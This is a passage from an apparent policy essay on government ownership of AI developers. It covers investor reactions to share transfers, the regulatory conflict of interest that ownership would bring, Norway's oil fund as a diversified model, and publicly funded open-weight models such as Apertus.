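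Investors would object that a one-off transfer might be repeated. Taking half the shares in existing companies doesn't undo the training already done, but developers need new money for the next model, and investors will be slower to provide it if they expect another transfer. A tax paid gradually in newly issued shares would make the cost more predictable but would also reduce the expected return on every new investment.

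A government that owned half of a developer would also have a financial reason to regulate it leniently. It might hesitate to delay a risky release or bring an antitrust case if doing so would lower the value of its shares. Norway's oil fund limits this problem by investing abroad and holding small stakes in thousands of companies. A fund that spread its holdings in the same way would have little say over how any AI developer behaved.

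Governments could instead pay for models and publish the weights. Swiss public universities did this in September 2025 with Apertus, a model trained on a public supercomputer. Everyone can use such a model without the government distributing shares or dividends, but the government would have to keep paying for new versions and the experiments behind them. A public laboratory could reduce that cost by building on published work, though it would probably remain behind companies that can spend more.
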